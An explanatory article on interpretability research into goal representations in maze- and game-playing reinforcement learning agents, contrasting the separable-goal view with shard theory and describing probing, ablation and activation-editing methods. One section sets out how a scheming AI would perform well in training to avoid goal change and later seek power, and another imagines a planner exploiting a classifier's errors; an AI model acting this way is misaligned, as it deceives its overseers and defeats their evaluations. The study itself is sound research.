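# Goal representations inside maze-solving and game-playing reinforcement learning agents

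## The agents, the games and the ways of looking inside them

Goal representations are the parts of a neural network, if any, that encode what the agent it controls is heading for. Researchers have looked for them in networks that learned to solve mazes or to play the platform game CoinRun, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or chess. These networks are small by current standards. The games make it easy to see where an agent is going, so researchers can check claims about a network's internals against what the agent does.

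A trained agent that walks up to a piece of cheese may have a goal slot, a separable part of its network that holds the goal and that the rest of the network reads. Someone could rewrite that part to direct all of the agent's skill toward a new target. Or the agent may have a collection of context-bound heuristics, which are learned tendencies to act in a certain way when certain features of the situation are present, such as stepping toward cheese that is close by. Both designs can get an agent to the cheese, so watching it succeed does not show which one it has. The question matters beyond mazes because some arguments that advanced AI systems might scheme against their developers assume something like a goal slot.

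### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually the picture on the screen, and takes an action. The game then returns a number called the reward, which in a maze is zero until the agent reaches the cheese. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The reward is not part of the observation and is used only to adjust the weights during training, so the finished network need not contain a description of what earned the reward.

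The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps an observation to probabilities over actions. Many agents have two outputs: the actor, which gives those probabilities, and the critic, which gives a single number estimating the reward still to come. Distant rewards count for less in this estimate. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90% of its value. In that paper's agents, the critic only guides training, and after training the actor alone determines the moves.

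Their training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between playing a batch of steps and updating the network on that batch. For each action it computes an advantage, roughly how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated. Let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one. The update then maximizes the average of

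min(r × advantage, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. After an action with a positive advantage, raising its probability beyond 1.2 times the old value brings no further gain, so one lucky batch cannot overhaul the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with a random policy scored at 0 and the best result at 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the same method without clipping averaged −0.39.

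### Grids that keep the layout of the screen

Most of the agents that play from pixels use a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds them up. The results form a grid called a channel. Each number in the grid is an activation, a value that the network computes while processing one observation. A layer has many windows, so it produces a stack of channels, and the next layer does the same to the whole stack. Deeper grids are usually coarser, but they keep the layout, so a number near the top right of a channel depends mainly on the top right of the screen. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a maze agent that has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations, halfway through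 its network. A person can view any channel as a rough map and see whether a bright spot moves when the cheese does.

A recurrent network also carries some activations over from one step to the next, so it can keep something it computed earlier, such as a plan. The best-studied Sokoban agents are recurrent. A network without recurrence carries nothing over between frames, so if it has a target, it must either compute the target again from each frame or have it built into the weights.

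### Games that change at test time

Several of these agents play games from Procgen, a set of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level, varying the layout, backgrounds and positions of objects. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left and must get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks in front of a gem.

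The variety stops agents from memorizing levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, the agents became competent at the early ones but did badly when the same kinds of level came in random order. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 random levels before they did about as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. The default games also require little or no memory, and networks without recurrence do about as well on them as recurrent ones.

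Varied layouts do not, however, determine which goal the agent uses its skills to pursue. If the cheese is in the top-right corner of every training maze, "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner" lead to the same square, so any path rewarded under one goal is rewarded under the other. More mazes of this kind would not favour either goal. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the two goals lead to different squares.

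Langosco and colleagues built several such pairs of training and test levels. For one, they changed Heist so that opening a chest earns reward and uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was closely correlated with reward. "Collect keys" is the agent's behavioural objective, the goal that best describes what it does. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what earned reward in training.

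They also gave a formal criterion for distinguishing goal misgeneralization from incompetence. It compares the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-seeking policies with its probability under a mixture of simple rules with no goal. If reward is low and the goal-seeking mixture fits better, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. On paths they scripted in a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to paths that led to the goal's old location, and about 7% to mostly random paths. Because the criterion uses only paths, a giant lookup table that produced the same moves would get the same score. Studying what is inside the agent therefore requires other methods.

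### Four tools on a network of three activations

An invented example shows how those methods work. A mouse stands in a corridor with cheese at one end, and its network has three activations. A is +1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. B always has the same value as A. C is +1 in every corridor, which gives the mouse a constant bias to the right. The network computes a score s = 2A + 0B + C, and the mouse steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^−s). This probability is 0.95 with the cheese on the right and 0.27 with the cheese on the left. The table gives the results of three of the methods, with the two edits made while the cheese is on the right.

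| Activation | Accuracy of a probe for the cheese's side | Probability of stepping right after zeroing | Probability of stepping right after resampling from a cheese-left run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| B | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 50% | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, to read a property from a network's activations. The experimenter runs the network on many corridors, labels each run with the side the cheese was on, and fits the probe. Here the probe succeeds perfectly on both A and B, even though B has no effect on what the mouse does, so a probe's success shows that information is present but not that the network uses it.

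Real networks have activations like B. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of unfiltered text and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors, which a maze agent does not have. But in a further experiment on artificial data, probes read properties from the networks with accuracy well above chance even when those properties were random with respect to the task.

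The problem is, if anything, worse for game agents. The cheese is on the screen, so a sufficiently flexible probe could find it from the raw pixels alone. In the agents of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and critic also share one convolutional stack, so an activation might track the cheese because the critic uses that information, even if the actor ignores it. Controls help somewhat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, recommends using simple probes and comparing them with the same kind of probe trained on random labels. It also warns that a probe's failure doesn't prove a property is absent, since the property can be present in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

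Ablation means removing an activation, most simply by setting it to zero, and measuring what changes. Zeroing B changes nothing, so the output doesn't depend on it. Zeroing A leaves only the lean to the right, and the mouse steps right with probability 0.73 wherever the cheese is. Zeroing C also changes the output, although C carries no information about the cheese. Ablation can therefore show that the output depends on an activation without showing what the activation encodes. Zero may also be a bad choice of value. A is never zero in a normal run, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, notes that zeroing typically takes a network outside the conditions it learned in. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is a little safer. C would stay at 1, so ablating it would not falsely suggest that it encodes the cheese.

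One variant combines probing with ablation. If a probe reads the property along a direction w, the experimenter replaces the activations h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes their component along w, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If the probe happened to read only B, the removal would not change the behaviour, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't use the cheese's position.

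Resampling replaces an activation with the value it had on another input. If the network runs with the cheese on the right but A takes its value from a cheese-left run, the mouse behaves exactly as if the cheese were on the left. The same swap on C changes nothing, since C is equal in both runs. Resampling therefore identifies activations that carry the difference between two inputs, and doesn't detect those that affect behavior but have the same value on both. Each swapped value is one the network really produces, though the combination may be new. For example, A at −1 with B at +1 never occurs in an ordinary corridor.

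Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. Suppose the network used the larger of A and B instead of A alone. With the cheese on the right, giving either one its cheese-left value would change nothing, because the other would still be +1, so each would look unnecessary. With the cheese on the left, giving either one its cheese-right value would send the mouse right, so each would look sufficient. Large networks do contain backup components like these. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from *The Hydra Effect* that backups made up for about 70% of the effect of removing a component, which makes an important component look minor. Zhang and Nanda (2023) also found, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, that using different metrics or different ways of corrupting the input could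 lead to different conclusions.

A steering vector is the difference between the activations on two inputs. The experimenter adds it to or subtracts it from the activations in later runs, often after scaling it. For the mouse, cheese-right minus cheese-left is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to a cheese-left run turns (−1, −1, 1) into (1, 1, 1), and the mouse steps right with probability 0.95. Adding it to a run where the cheese is already on the right gives (3, 3, 1), values that no corridor produces, so the result depends on how the network treats them. The vector changes B as much as A, but the change to B contributes nothing, so a vector that works may not show which activations caused the effect. Barez and colleagues add that a vector found on one kind of input may fail on another. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of language models, still rightly treats reading plus steering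 as a stricter test than either alone, because B passes a probe but editing B alone does not change the mouse's step.

### What would count as a goal slot

With these tools the two accounts can be held to four tests.

A candidate for a goal slot has to be localized, meaning that researchers can identify a set of activations, small relative to the whole network, that encodes the target. The set can include multiple activations in different parts of the network. Mini and colleagues describe the goal representations in their maze agent as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", but several channels that all track the cheese could still form a slot.

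A candidate goal representation also has to cause behaviour. Ablating or resampling it should change where the agent goes, and doing the same to other activations should not. Some leeway is fair because Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified circuit typically accounts for only 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Context-bound heuristics can meet both of these demands. A tendency to step toward nearby cheese has to be implemented somewhere, and removing it changes what the agent does. Redirection is where the two accounts differ. Rewriting a goal slot should send the agent to any target it could otherwise reach, with its full competence, by a sensible route around walls and past enemies. Heuristics should respond only to some edits, depending on whether the edited target falls where a heuristic applies. A useful baseline is how often the agent reaches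 the same square when the real cheese is moved there. Matching that baseline would still not show that the edited representation is a goal, because A in the toy network could equally be the mouse's perception of the cheese.

The remaining test is whether the candidate works the same way across contexts. Suppose the mouse's network multiplied A by 1 in short corridors and by 0 in long ones before computing the score. In short corridors, every result in the table would still hold. In long ones, a probe would still read the cheese's side from A perfectly, but resampling A would have no effect, and the mouse would step right with probability 0.73 wherever the cheese was. An experimenter who had tried only short corridors would report a goal slot. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results hold only for the inputs tested, so experimenters have to repeat the same edit across different layouts,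 distances and starting points.

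## The view that a trained agent contains a separable goal

The case for expecting a separable goal predates the experiments on maze agents, and much of it comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training searches step by step through possible settings of a network's weights for ones that score better. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would follow if the resulting network also did some searching of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because its search runs one level below the training process.

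"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal process, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Similarly, a maze agent that always reaches the cheese could be searching for actions that score well on an internal objective, or it could be reaching the cheese without any such search.

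Training scores the network by the base objective. If the agent does search, the network scores its own options by a second objective, called the mesa-objective. In the paper's example, every door in the training mazes is red, so training could produce a network whose mesa-objective is "reach something red". In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, that network would search using its mesa-objective and so navigate competently to the red objects.

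Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. In many existing systems, they thought, training did most of the optimization and left behind well-tuned heuristics. Chess was a likely exception, because an ordinary network that learned to play it well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which examines moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. They also acknowledged that they were assuming a network that searches will have a coherent objective.

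### From a search to a replaceable target

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed to "just retarget the search". He assumed that an AI has some internal concept of what people want it to aim at, and that training has given it a general-purpose search process. Researchers would locate both and set the search's input to the concept. In a maze agent, the equivalent would be to find the activations that hold the target and write another square into them. A network could instead search for routes with "cheese" built into every step of the calculation, which would leave no separate target to rewrite.

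Many readers found the word "search" confusing, so Wentworth explained it in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). A general-purpose search takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. The standard path-finding algorithm A* does this for maps, since it accepts any start and any end. Wentworth expects a replaceable target because searches work well when they call themselves. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to find a route to Sacramento first, and the same routine can find both routes if the destination is an input. Similarly, a mouse whose cheese lies behind a wall can plan a route to a gap in it and then from the gap to the cheese. The routine has to accept both targets, even if only cheese ever earned reward.

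An efficient search also needs rules of thumb about where to look first. Wentworth argued that these usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so they need not tie the search to one goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the target, ignoring walls, is a useful guide whichever square is the target. Unlike context-bound heuristics, these rules guide a search rather than trigger actions directly. A network could have many of them and still have a goal slot.

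Critics commenting on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* thought that giving an agent's search a new goal worked better for mazes than for harder tasks. One pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, which speeds up its search with heuristics that are only good for winning. To make it keep as many pawns as possible instead, someone would have to replace those heuristics as well as the goal, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Another argued that if a system considers only a few plans, the result depends mostly on how it came up with them, so changing the criterion for choosing among them may achieve little. Wentworth answered that only the "outermost call" of the search needs a new target, and that the search could still set its own subgoals. The second critic accepted that a trained system could be built this way but still expected real ones to be more specialized.

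### Why training might favour one routine and a variable

The compactness argument assumes that training favors policies with short descriptions. In a hypothetical maze with 100 open squares, a table of moves toward one fixed target has 99 entries, one for each other square, while a table covering every possible target has 100 × 99 = 9,900. A path-finding routine stays the same length however many targets it serves, and specifying one of the 100 squares as the target takes only 7 bits. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argued that if a single maze is long and complicated enough, a list of every turn is longer than a general method for solving mazes, so training on that maze alone might produce an agent that can solve all mazes.

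Wentworth argued that training prefers short descriptions because a policy that needs fewer of the network's parameters leaves the rest free to vary. More settings of the weights then implement that policy, so training is more likely to land on one of them. Ivan Vendrov disputed this in the comments on *What's General-Purpose Search*, arguing that common training methods favour small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to compress large language models 10 to 100 times, but in practice they managed about twofold before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network with half its parameters free would already have a great deal of slack, and that he had some mathematics hinting that the preferences for small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent. The exchange did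 not settle the matter, though Vendrov said that the post as a whole had moved him substantially toward expecting searches like A*.

A search algorithm has a short description but runs slowly, so Hubinger and colleagues expected limits on running time to favour heuristics computed in advance. A maze agent without recurrence must choose each move in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which leaves little computation for search, so a learned search is more plausible in recurrent networks. Training must also be able to reach the search through small improvements, but a partial search algorithm may be useless.

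The paper's other main argument concerns variety, and it comes with a simple model. Suppose that training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still in play. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x). Training spreads what is left over N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The best x is the one that maximizes

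(P − f(x))/N + x.

The paper doesn't specify f. If f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the maximum is at x = N/2 until the budget runs out. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning in advance supplies 997.5 bits for each and search supplies 5. With 100 kinds, tuning supplies 75 and search supplies 50. At 200, search uses the whole budget. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that no two situations share a useful policy. Mazes don't fit that assumption well, because stepping toward nearby cheese helps in thousands of them, so ten thousand mazes may amount to only a few kinds of situation.

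A more direct argument applies when the target's location varies between mazes. Suppose two mazes are identical except that the cheese is to the mouse's left in one and to its right in the other. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese in both must have activations that differ between them, so it has some variable for the target. But the toy mouse's activation A is also such a variable, and it feeds only one rule about which way to step. A variable is a goal slot only if many skills use it, and the case for that still depends on the argument from compactness.

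Goal misgeneralization provides some evidence of such sharing. The Heist agent that Langosco and colleagues trained still navigated and used keys when it was collecting more of them than it needed. If its skills and its target were inseparable, one might expect new conditions to spoil both. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on *What's General-Purpose Search*, argued that agents often meet problems whose solutions they cannot have memorized, which puts direct pressure on them to become general. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this. Yet some simple habits also work almost anywhere. A CoinRun player that keeps moving right and jumps over obstacles will look competent on new levels even though it has no target that anyone could rewrite.

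### Why scheming requires a goal that persists

The idea of a goal slot has attracted attention largely because of what it would mean for much more capable systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, and called such a system a schemer. A schemer would have to understand that it is in training, which is far beyond a maze agent. It would also have to care about what happens after the period over which training pushes it to do well, and conclude that scoring well now will bring it, or other AIs, more power.

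A schemer's goal has to make the system behave well during training and then stop behaving well when it has a chance to take power. A tendency that is active in only one of these contexts cannot do both. In the most common account, the schemer also scores well to prevent training from changing its goal. That works only if the goal can survive while training continues to adjust the weights around it, and Carlsmith doubted that it would if goals and abilities are intertwined.

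Carlsmith used the terms "goal slot" and "goal-pursuing engine" to describe an assumption he saw in much of the discussion, that training can change the contents of the slot and the engine will smoothly pursue the new goal. He called this "clean" goal-directedness, but thought it quite likely that real systems would be "messy", with goals that emerge from many locally activated heuristics and impulses. He didn't think messiness rules out scheming, since people are messy and still seek power, but he saw a case that schemers need cleaner goals than other systems. His example was AlphaStar, an AI trained to play the video game StarCraft. It adapts to win under varied conditions but is brittle in other ways, and it would have to be substantially more goal-directed to scheme. His estimate of about 25% for scheming applies only to systems that are already coherently goal-directed and aware of their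 situation, so it doesn't measure how often training produces goal slots.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) used the label "goal realism" for a view they opposed, that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour and explain it. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that talk of goals only summarizes patterns of behaviour. They quoted Carlsmith's description of the goal slot as an example of realism, though he was describing an assumption he had doubts about.

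Wentworth comes much closer to holding the view. He gave a relatively high chance that trained systems would have "a reusable general-purpose search module which takes in an explicit objective", if the architecture is expressive enough and the training environment varied enough. At the end of 2025, in *The Plan* (2025), he still proposed finding a good target among an AI's concepts and retargeting the search, and he described this as a median plan among many possible ones. His recent work is on the first half of this plan, how minds come to form concepts that match the world. The post offers no new evidence that trained networks contain such a search module.

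### What a strong and a weak version predict

Authors who hold this view rely on different versions of it. The strong version, which is Carlsmith's "clean" picture, says that an agent has one goal, held in one place, which all its skills serve. The weak version says only that the agent has a target variable, perhaps with copies in several places, which its skills read and researchers could rewrite. The weak version doesn't require the agent to search, because trained reflexes could read the variable too. It also gives less support to arguments for scheming, because rewriting the variable changes where the agent is heading now, but whatever put the cheese's position there may be spread through the weights.

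In a maze, both versions predict that editing the agent's stored position for the cheese can redirect the mouse as well as moving the real cheese would. Under the strong version, an edit in one place is enough. Under the weak version, editing one copy of the position may have only a partial effect, because the other copies still hold the old position, but editing all of them should have the full effect.

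CoinRun is a harder case for the view because the coin is always at the far right in the standard game, so training gives the network little reason to keep a variable for where to go. If the strong version still holds, the network stores a single goal, either the coin or the right-hand end, and rewriting it should make the player stop halfway or turn back for something it has passed. On the weak version, the critic might have its own copy of the coin's position, and changing that copy would alter the estimated reward but not the player's moves.

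The arguments for a learned search apply best to Sokoban, because its targets vary and its best-studied agents are recurrent. Some researchers have offered one of these networks as an example of a mesa-optimizer. The player has to push boxes onto marked squares, and a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck permanently. If the agent has a separable goal, editing its representation of a marked square's position should therefore change the whole plan, including the order of the pushes. The strong version of this view holds that the network stores those positions in one place. The weak version allows copies in several layers, and an edit might have to be repeated at every step because each frame shows the real square again. Editing the planned moves would be a different experiment, since an agent can follow an altered plan without having a replaceable goal.

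A chess network could learn to search without having a goal that can be replaced. The aim is checkmate in every game, so training could build it into every part of the network, as the Stockfish objection suggests. If the strong version of the view is right, researchers could still find the goal, replace it with another, such as keeping as many pawns as possible, and the network would play skillfully toward the new goal. The weak version might hold only for subgoals that change from position to position, such as winning the queen. A chess network that looks ahead but cannot be redirected would fit what Hubinger and colleagues expected of chess, but it would not support Wentworth's claim that the target can be swapped.

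## The view that a trained agent runs context-bound heuristics

In 2022 Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others proposed a rival view, shard theory, which holds that reward during training strengthens whatever computation led to it. An agent earns reward in many kinds of situations, so it acquires many influences on its actions, called shards. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. In Turner and Pope's example, a baby tastes juice, the sugar triggers reward in its brain, and the reward strengthens whatever made the baby grab the juice. The baby then tends to reach for juice when it sees some. It may also have a shard for playing with toys and another for getting adults' attention, and the situation determines which shard most influences its actions.

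In a small agent, such as a mouse that steps toward nearby cheese, a shard is much the same thing as a context-bound heuristic. In more capable agents, Turner and Pope expect most shards to be about things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and to influence a planner instead of choosing actions directly. *Shard Theory*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, describes large networks whose shards are sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another.

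### How one reward strengthens several tendencies

PPO belongs to a family of methods called policy gradients. In their simplest form, they change each weight after an action by

step size × advantage × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the log of the action's probability rises with that weight. Reward enters only through the advantage, which scales the whole update. The slope depends on which activations were on at the time.

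In a version of the toy mouse without activation B, the weights on A and C start at zero. A is +1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, while C is always +1. If every training corridor has the cheese on the right, A and C are both +1 at every step, so each update changes their weights by the same amount. Once both weights reach 2, the mouse steps right in these corridors with probability 0.98. If the cheese is then on the left, the score is 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 0, and the mouse steps right half the time. It has learned a pull toward the cheese and an equally strong pull to the right, and nothing in the network makes one of them its real goal. If the cheese had been on the left in half the training corridors, rewarded steps to the left would have raised the weight on A and lowered the weight on C, so the pull to the right would have faded.

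The AI researcher Beren Millidge readily accepted part of this view in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022). He distinguished solving each problem afresh from amortizing, which means computing responses during training and storing them. Policy gradients amortize, so he read shards as stored behaviours. He found it harder to see why behaviour should split into distinct shards, or what it would mean for them to compete inside a network. The update rule partly explains why behaviour might split. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so the weight doesn't change in situations where that activation is zero, and situations that switch on different activations train different weights. But many situations switch on the same activations, and training could produce one shared routine for them, as Wentworth's compactness argument would suggest.

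### Why the agent need not seek reward

Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward won't necessarily make them seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In training mazes like those with the red doors, an agent that heads for red things scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but it didn't produce animals that care mainly about spreading them.

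Turner limited the argument to methods like PPO. He later conceded that language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, which makes them more likely to seek it than he had thought in 2022. The maze network had learned nothing about reward before its training began.

However, the argument does not show that an agent runs on heuristics, because it is equally consistent with the network Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which has the single, separable goal of reaching red things.

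### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope defended in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, is a more philosophical version of the heuristics view. If they are right, "the mouse wants cheese" is shorthand for many learned dispositions, such as turning left at one fork and right at another, and does not refer to a separate part of the network that produces them.

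Belrose and Pope discuss the example of a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether the frog aims at flies or at little black dots, because both aims catch the same number of flies where the dots are flies. He took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope attribute the problem to his assumption that the frog has an inner goal with precise content. Similarly, if a mouse's cheese was always in the top-right corner, its behavior doesn't show whether it aims at the cheese or the corner, at least until researchers move the cheese.

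Proponents of this view also argue that behaviour is more fundamental than goals, since an agent's goal cannot change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation. But the same is true of a route-finding program that stores its destination in a separate variable, because changing the destination changes the route. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that an agent stores its goal separately from the rest of its computation.

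Belrose and Pope's engineering argument is a stronger objection to the goal slot. They quote Millidge, who argues that a system able to take on any goal must keep track of information irrelevant to its current one and forgo shortcuts that work for only one goal. A mouse that earned reward only near the top-right corner could save computation by never working out how to reach the bottom left. Wentworth's argument is about the length of the routine, whereas Millidge's is about what the network has to learn and keep track of, and it isn't obvious which matters more in training. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. That is a good reason for engineers not to build a goal slot, but it is weaker evidence that a network trained as a whole wouldn't develop one.

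Even an explicit objective may be a poor guide to what a system does, so finding one inside a network would not be enough to predict the network's behavior. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many operation plans, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The result depends on which plans the model generates as well as on the classifier. With enough plans to choose from, the planner might pick one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating.

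### Objections to shard theory

One sympathetic critic complained at the end of 2022 that shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. *Exploring shard like behavior*, a later study of the maze agent, still describes the mechanistic definition as an open question. Without a definition, a proponent could invent a shard to explain anything an agent does.

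Proponents reply that the theory ties each shard to the agent's history of reward. A strong pull toward the bottom-left corner, where the mouse starts and where larger training mazes never placed cheese, would count against the theory. This constrains it, but "similar situations" is still vague. Cheese can be close to the mouse or to the corner, measured in steps or in a straight line, and the theory doesn't specify how much each distance should matter. The single-goal view has a similar problem, because a sufficiently contrived objective can fit almost any behaviour.

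Others thought the theory merely restated a common assumption in machine learning, that networks are sets of heuristics. Turner answered that people who say this usually mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas he meant heuristics that chain together and interlock to produce intelligence.

It is unclear how far results from a weak agent carry over to better ones. A commenter on Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner's statistical analysis of the maze agent's choices objected that the agent was too weak to show much about smarter agents. The commenter expected "it finds cheese" to become the simpler and more accurate description as performance improved, and offered even odds that DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time. Turner expected the mixed behaviour to persist through many slight changes to training.

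Shard theorists expect that in advanced agents, shards capable of planning will steer the agent away from situations that activate its other shards. Those other shards would then receive less reinforcement and lose influence. If so, a small agent could run on heuristics while a more capable one came closer to having a single goal.

### A prediction about straight lines

Before the maze project began, Turner proposed a behavioural test. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In the test mazes it could be anywhere, so the mouse often reached a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. Turner predicted that, for a given walking distance to the cheese, the mouse would be more likely to choose it when the straight-line distance was shorter.

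Grietzer and Turner explain why a simple goal-seeking agent would not behave this way. If the agent assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts them over time, only the number of steps matters. Cheese 20 steps away is worth the same whether it is just behind a wall or far across the maze. Under shard theory, either kind of nearness could activate the tendency to approach cheese, because the rewarded moves in training were mostly toward cheese that was close both in steps and in a straight line.

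The data later supported this prediction only weakly. Even strong support would not have ruled out a search, because a search with limited computation might use straight-line distance to decide where to look first and so miss cheese that is far away by that measure.

After the first phase of experiments, but before publishing the results, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) invited other people to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One question was whether the network planned with a single objective, had several goals that different contexts activated, or had something stranger. One forecaster gave a 0.5% chance to a single objective and a 7% chance that hand-editing activations could not redirect the mouse to a range of places. Another also thought a single objective would be surprising, but gave a 75% chance that redirection was impossible, under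 a stricter wording that required it to work in at least three quarters of mazes.

The first forecaster also gave about a 12% chance that researchers could change what the mouse was trying to do without affecting its general skill at mazes. That estimate excluded edits that only changed where the network perceived the cheese. This forecaster would have considered successful redirection poor evidence of a separable goal.

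### Where the two views part

The table sets out five questions on which the views differ and which experiments on these agents can address.

| Question | Separable goal | Context-bound heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers rewrite the target? | Yes, to any place the agent could otherwise reach | Only where an existing heuristic responds to the edit |
| Does rewriting it change a goal or a perception? | A goal: the agent can still register where the cheese is and head elsewhere | A perception: the agent acts as if the cheese had moved |
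| What chooses among targets? | One objective that weighs them all | Whichever tendencies the situation activates most strongly |
| Do the network's values match its behaviour? | Usually, if actor and critic use the same goal | Not necessarily, since each can learn its own associations |
| Do its plans consult a goal? | Yes, so changing the goal changes the whole plan | Not necessarily, since learned rules can produce a sequence of moves |

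Rewriting activation A redirects the toy mouse even though A feeds only one heuristic, which shows why the question about perception arises.

Watching the mouse along its whole route helps show how it chooses among targets. An agent with one consistent objective would plan any detour for cheese from the start, while one with heuristics might set off for the corner and change course when it happened to pass near the cheese. Grietzer and Turner suspected that the maze agent's priorities shifted with its location, but choices at a single fork cannot show this.

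Values are harder to interpret. TurnTrout asked forecasters how often the actor's most probable move would lead to the square that the critic rated highest. Frequent disagreement would count against a goal that both outputs share, but it would not rule out a goal that only the actor uses. Agreement is not conclusive either, because an actor and critic with separate heuristics could both have learned that squares near the cheese are good.

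A network could also plan without using a goal. It might predict its next move, apply the same learned tendencies to the resulting position, and repeat this for several moves. Editing one planned move could then change the later ones, even though no goal was involved.

A position between the two views is also possible, in which an agent has targets that researchers can rewrite but whose influence depends on context. For example, a maze network might store the cheese's position in several channels that many of its skills use, yet give that position more weight when the cheese is near the top-right corner. This fits both the weak version of the separable-goal view and shard theory, since a shard can be about an object whose position the network represents. If the maze agent works this way, editing the stored position should redirect the mouse along sensible routes, but more reliably to some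 parts of the maze than to others.

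## Moving a maze agent's target by editing its activations

The most direct test of redirection used one of the fifteen maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The networks differed in where the cheese appeared during training, with network n trained on cheese placed on a random open square in the n by n block at the top right. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with n = 5. In new mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, its mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region, while networks trained on larger blocks were generally better at finding cheese anywhere.

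Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and solid wall filled the rest of the grid around the smaller ones. They have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. At every step, the network's input is a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze. The network has no memory, so an edit to its activations lasts only one step unless researchers repeat it.

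The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, arranged in three blocks of five. Each block begins with a convolutional layer and a pooling step that halves the width and height of the grid, so the three blocks shrink it from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8. The other four layers in each block form two pairs, and each pair adds its output to its input. After the third block, fully connected layers combine information from all positions and produce the action probabilities.

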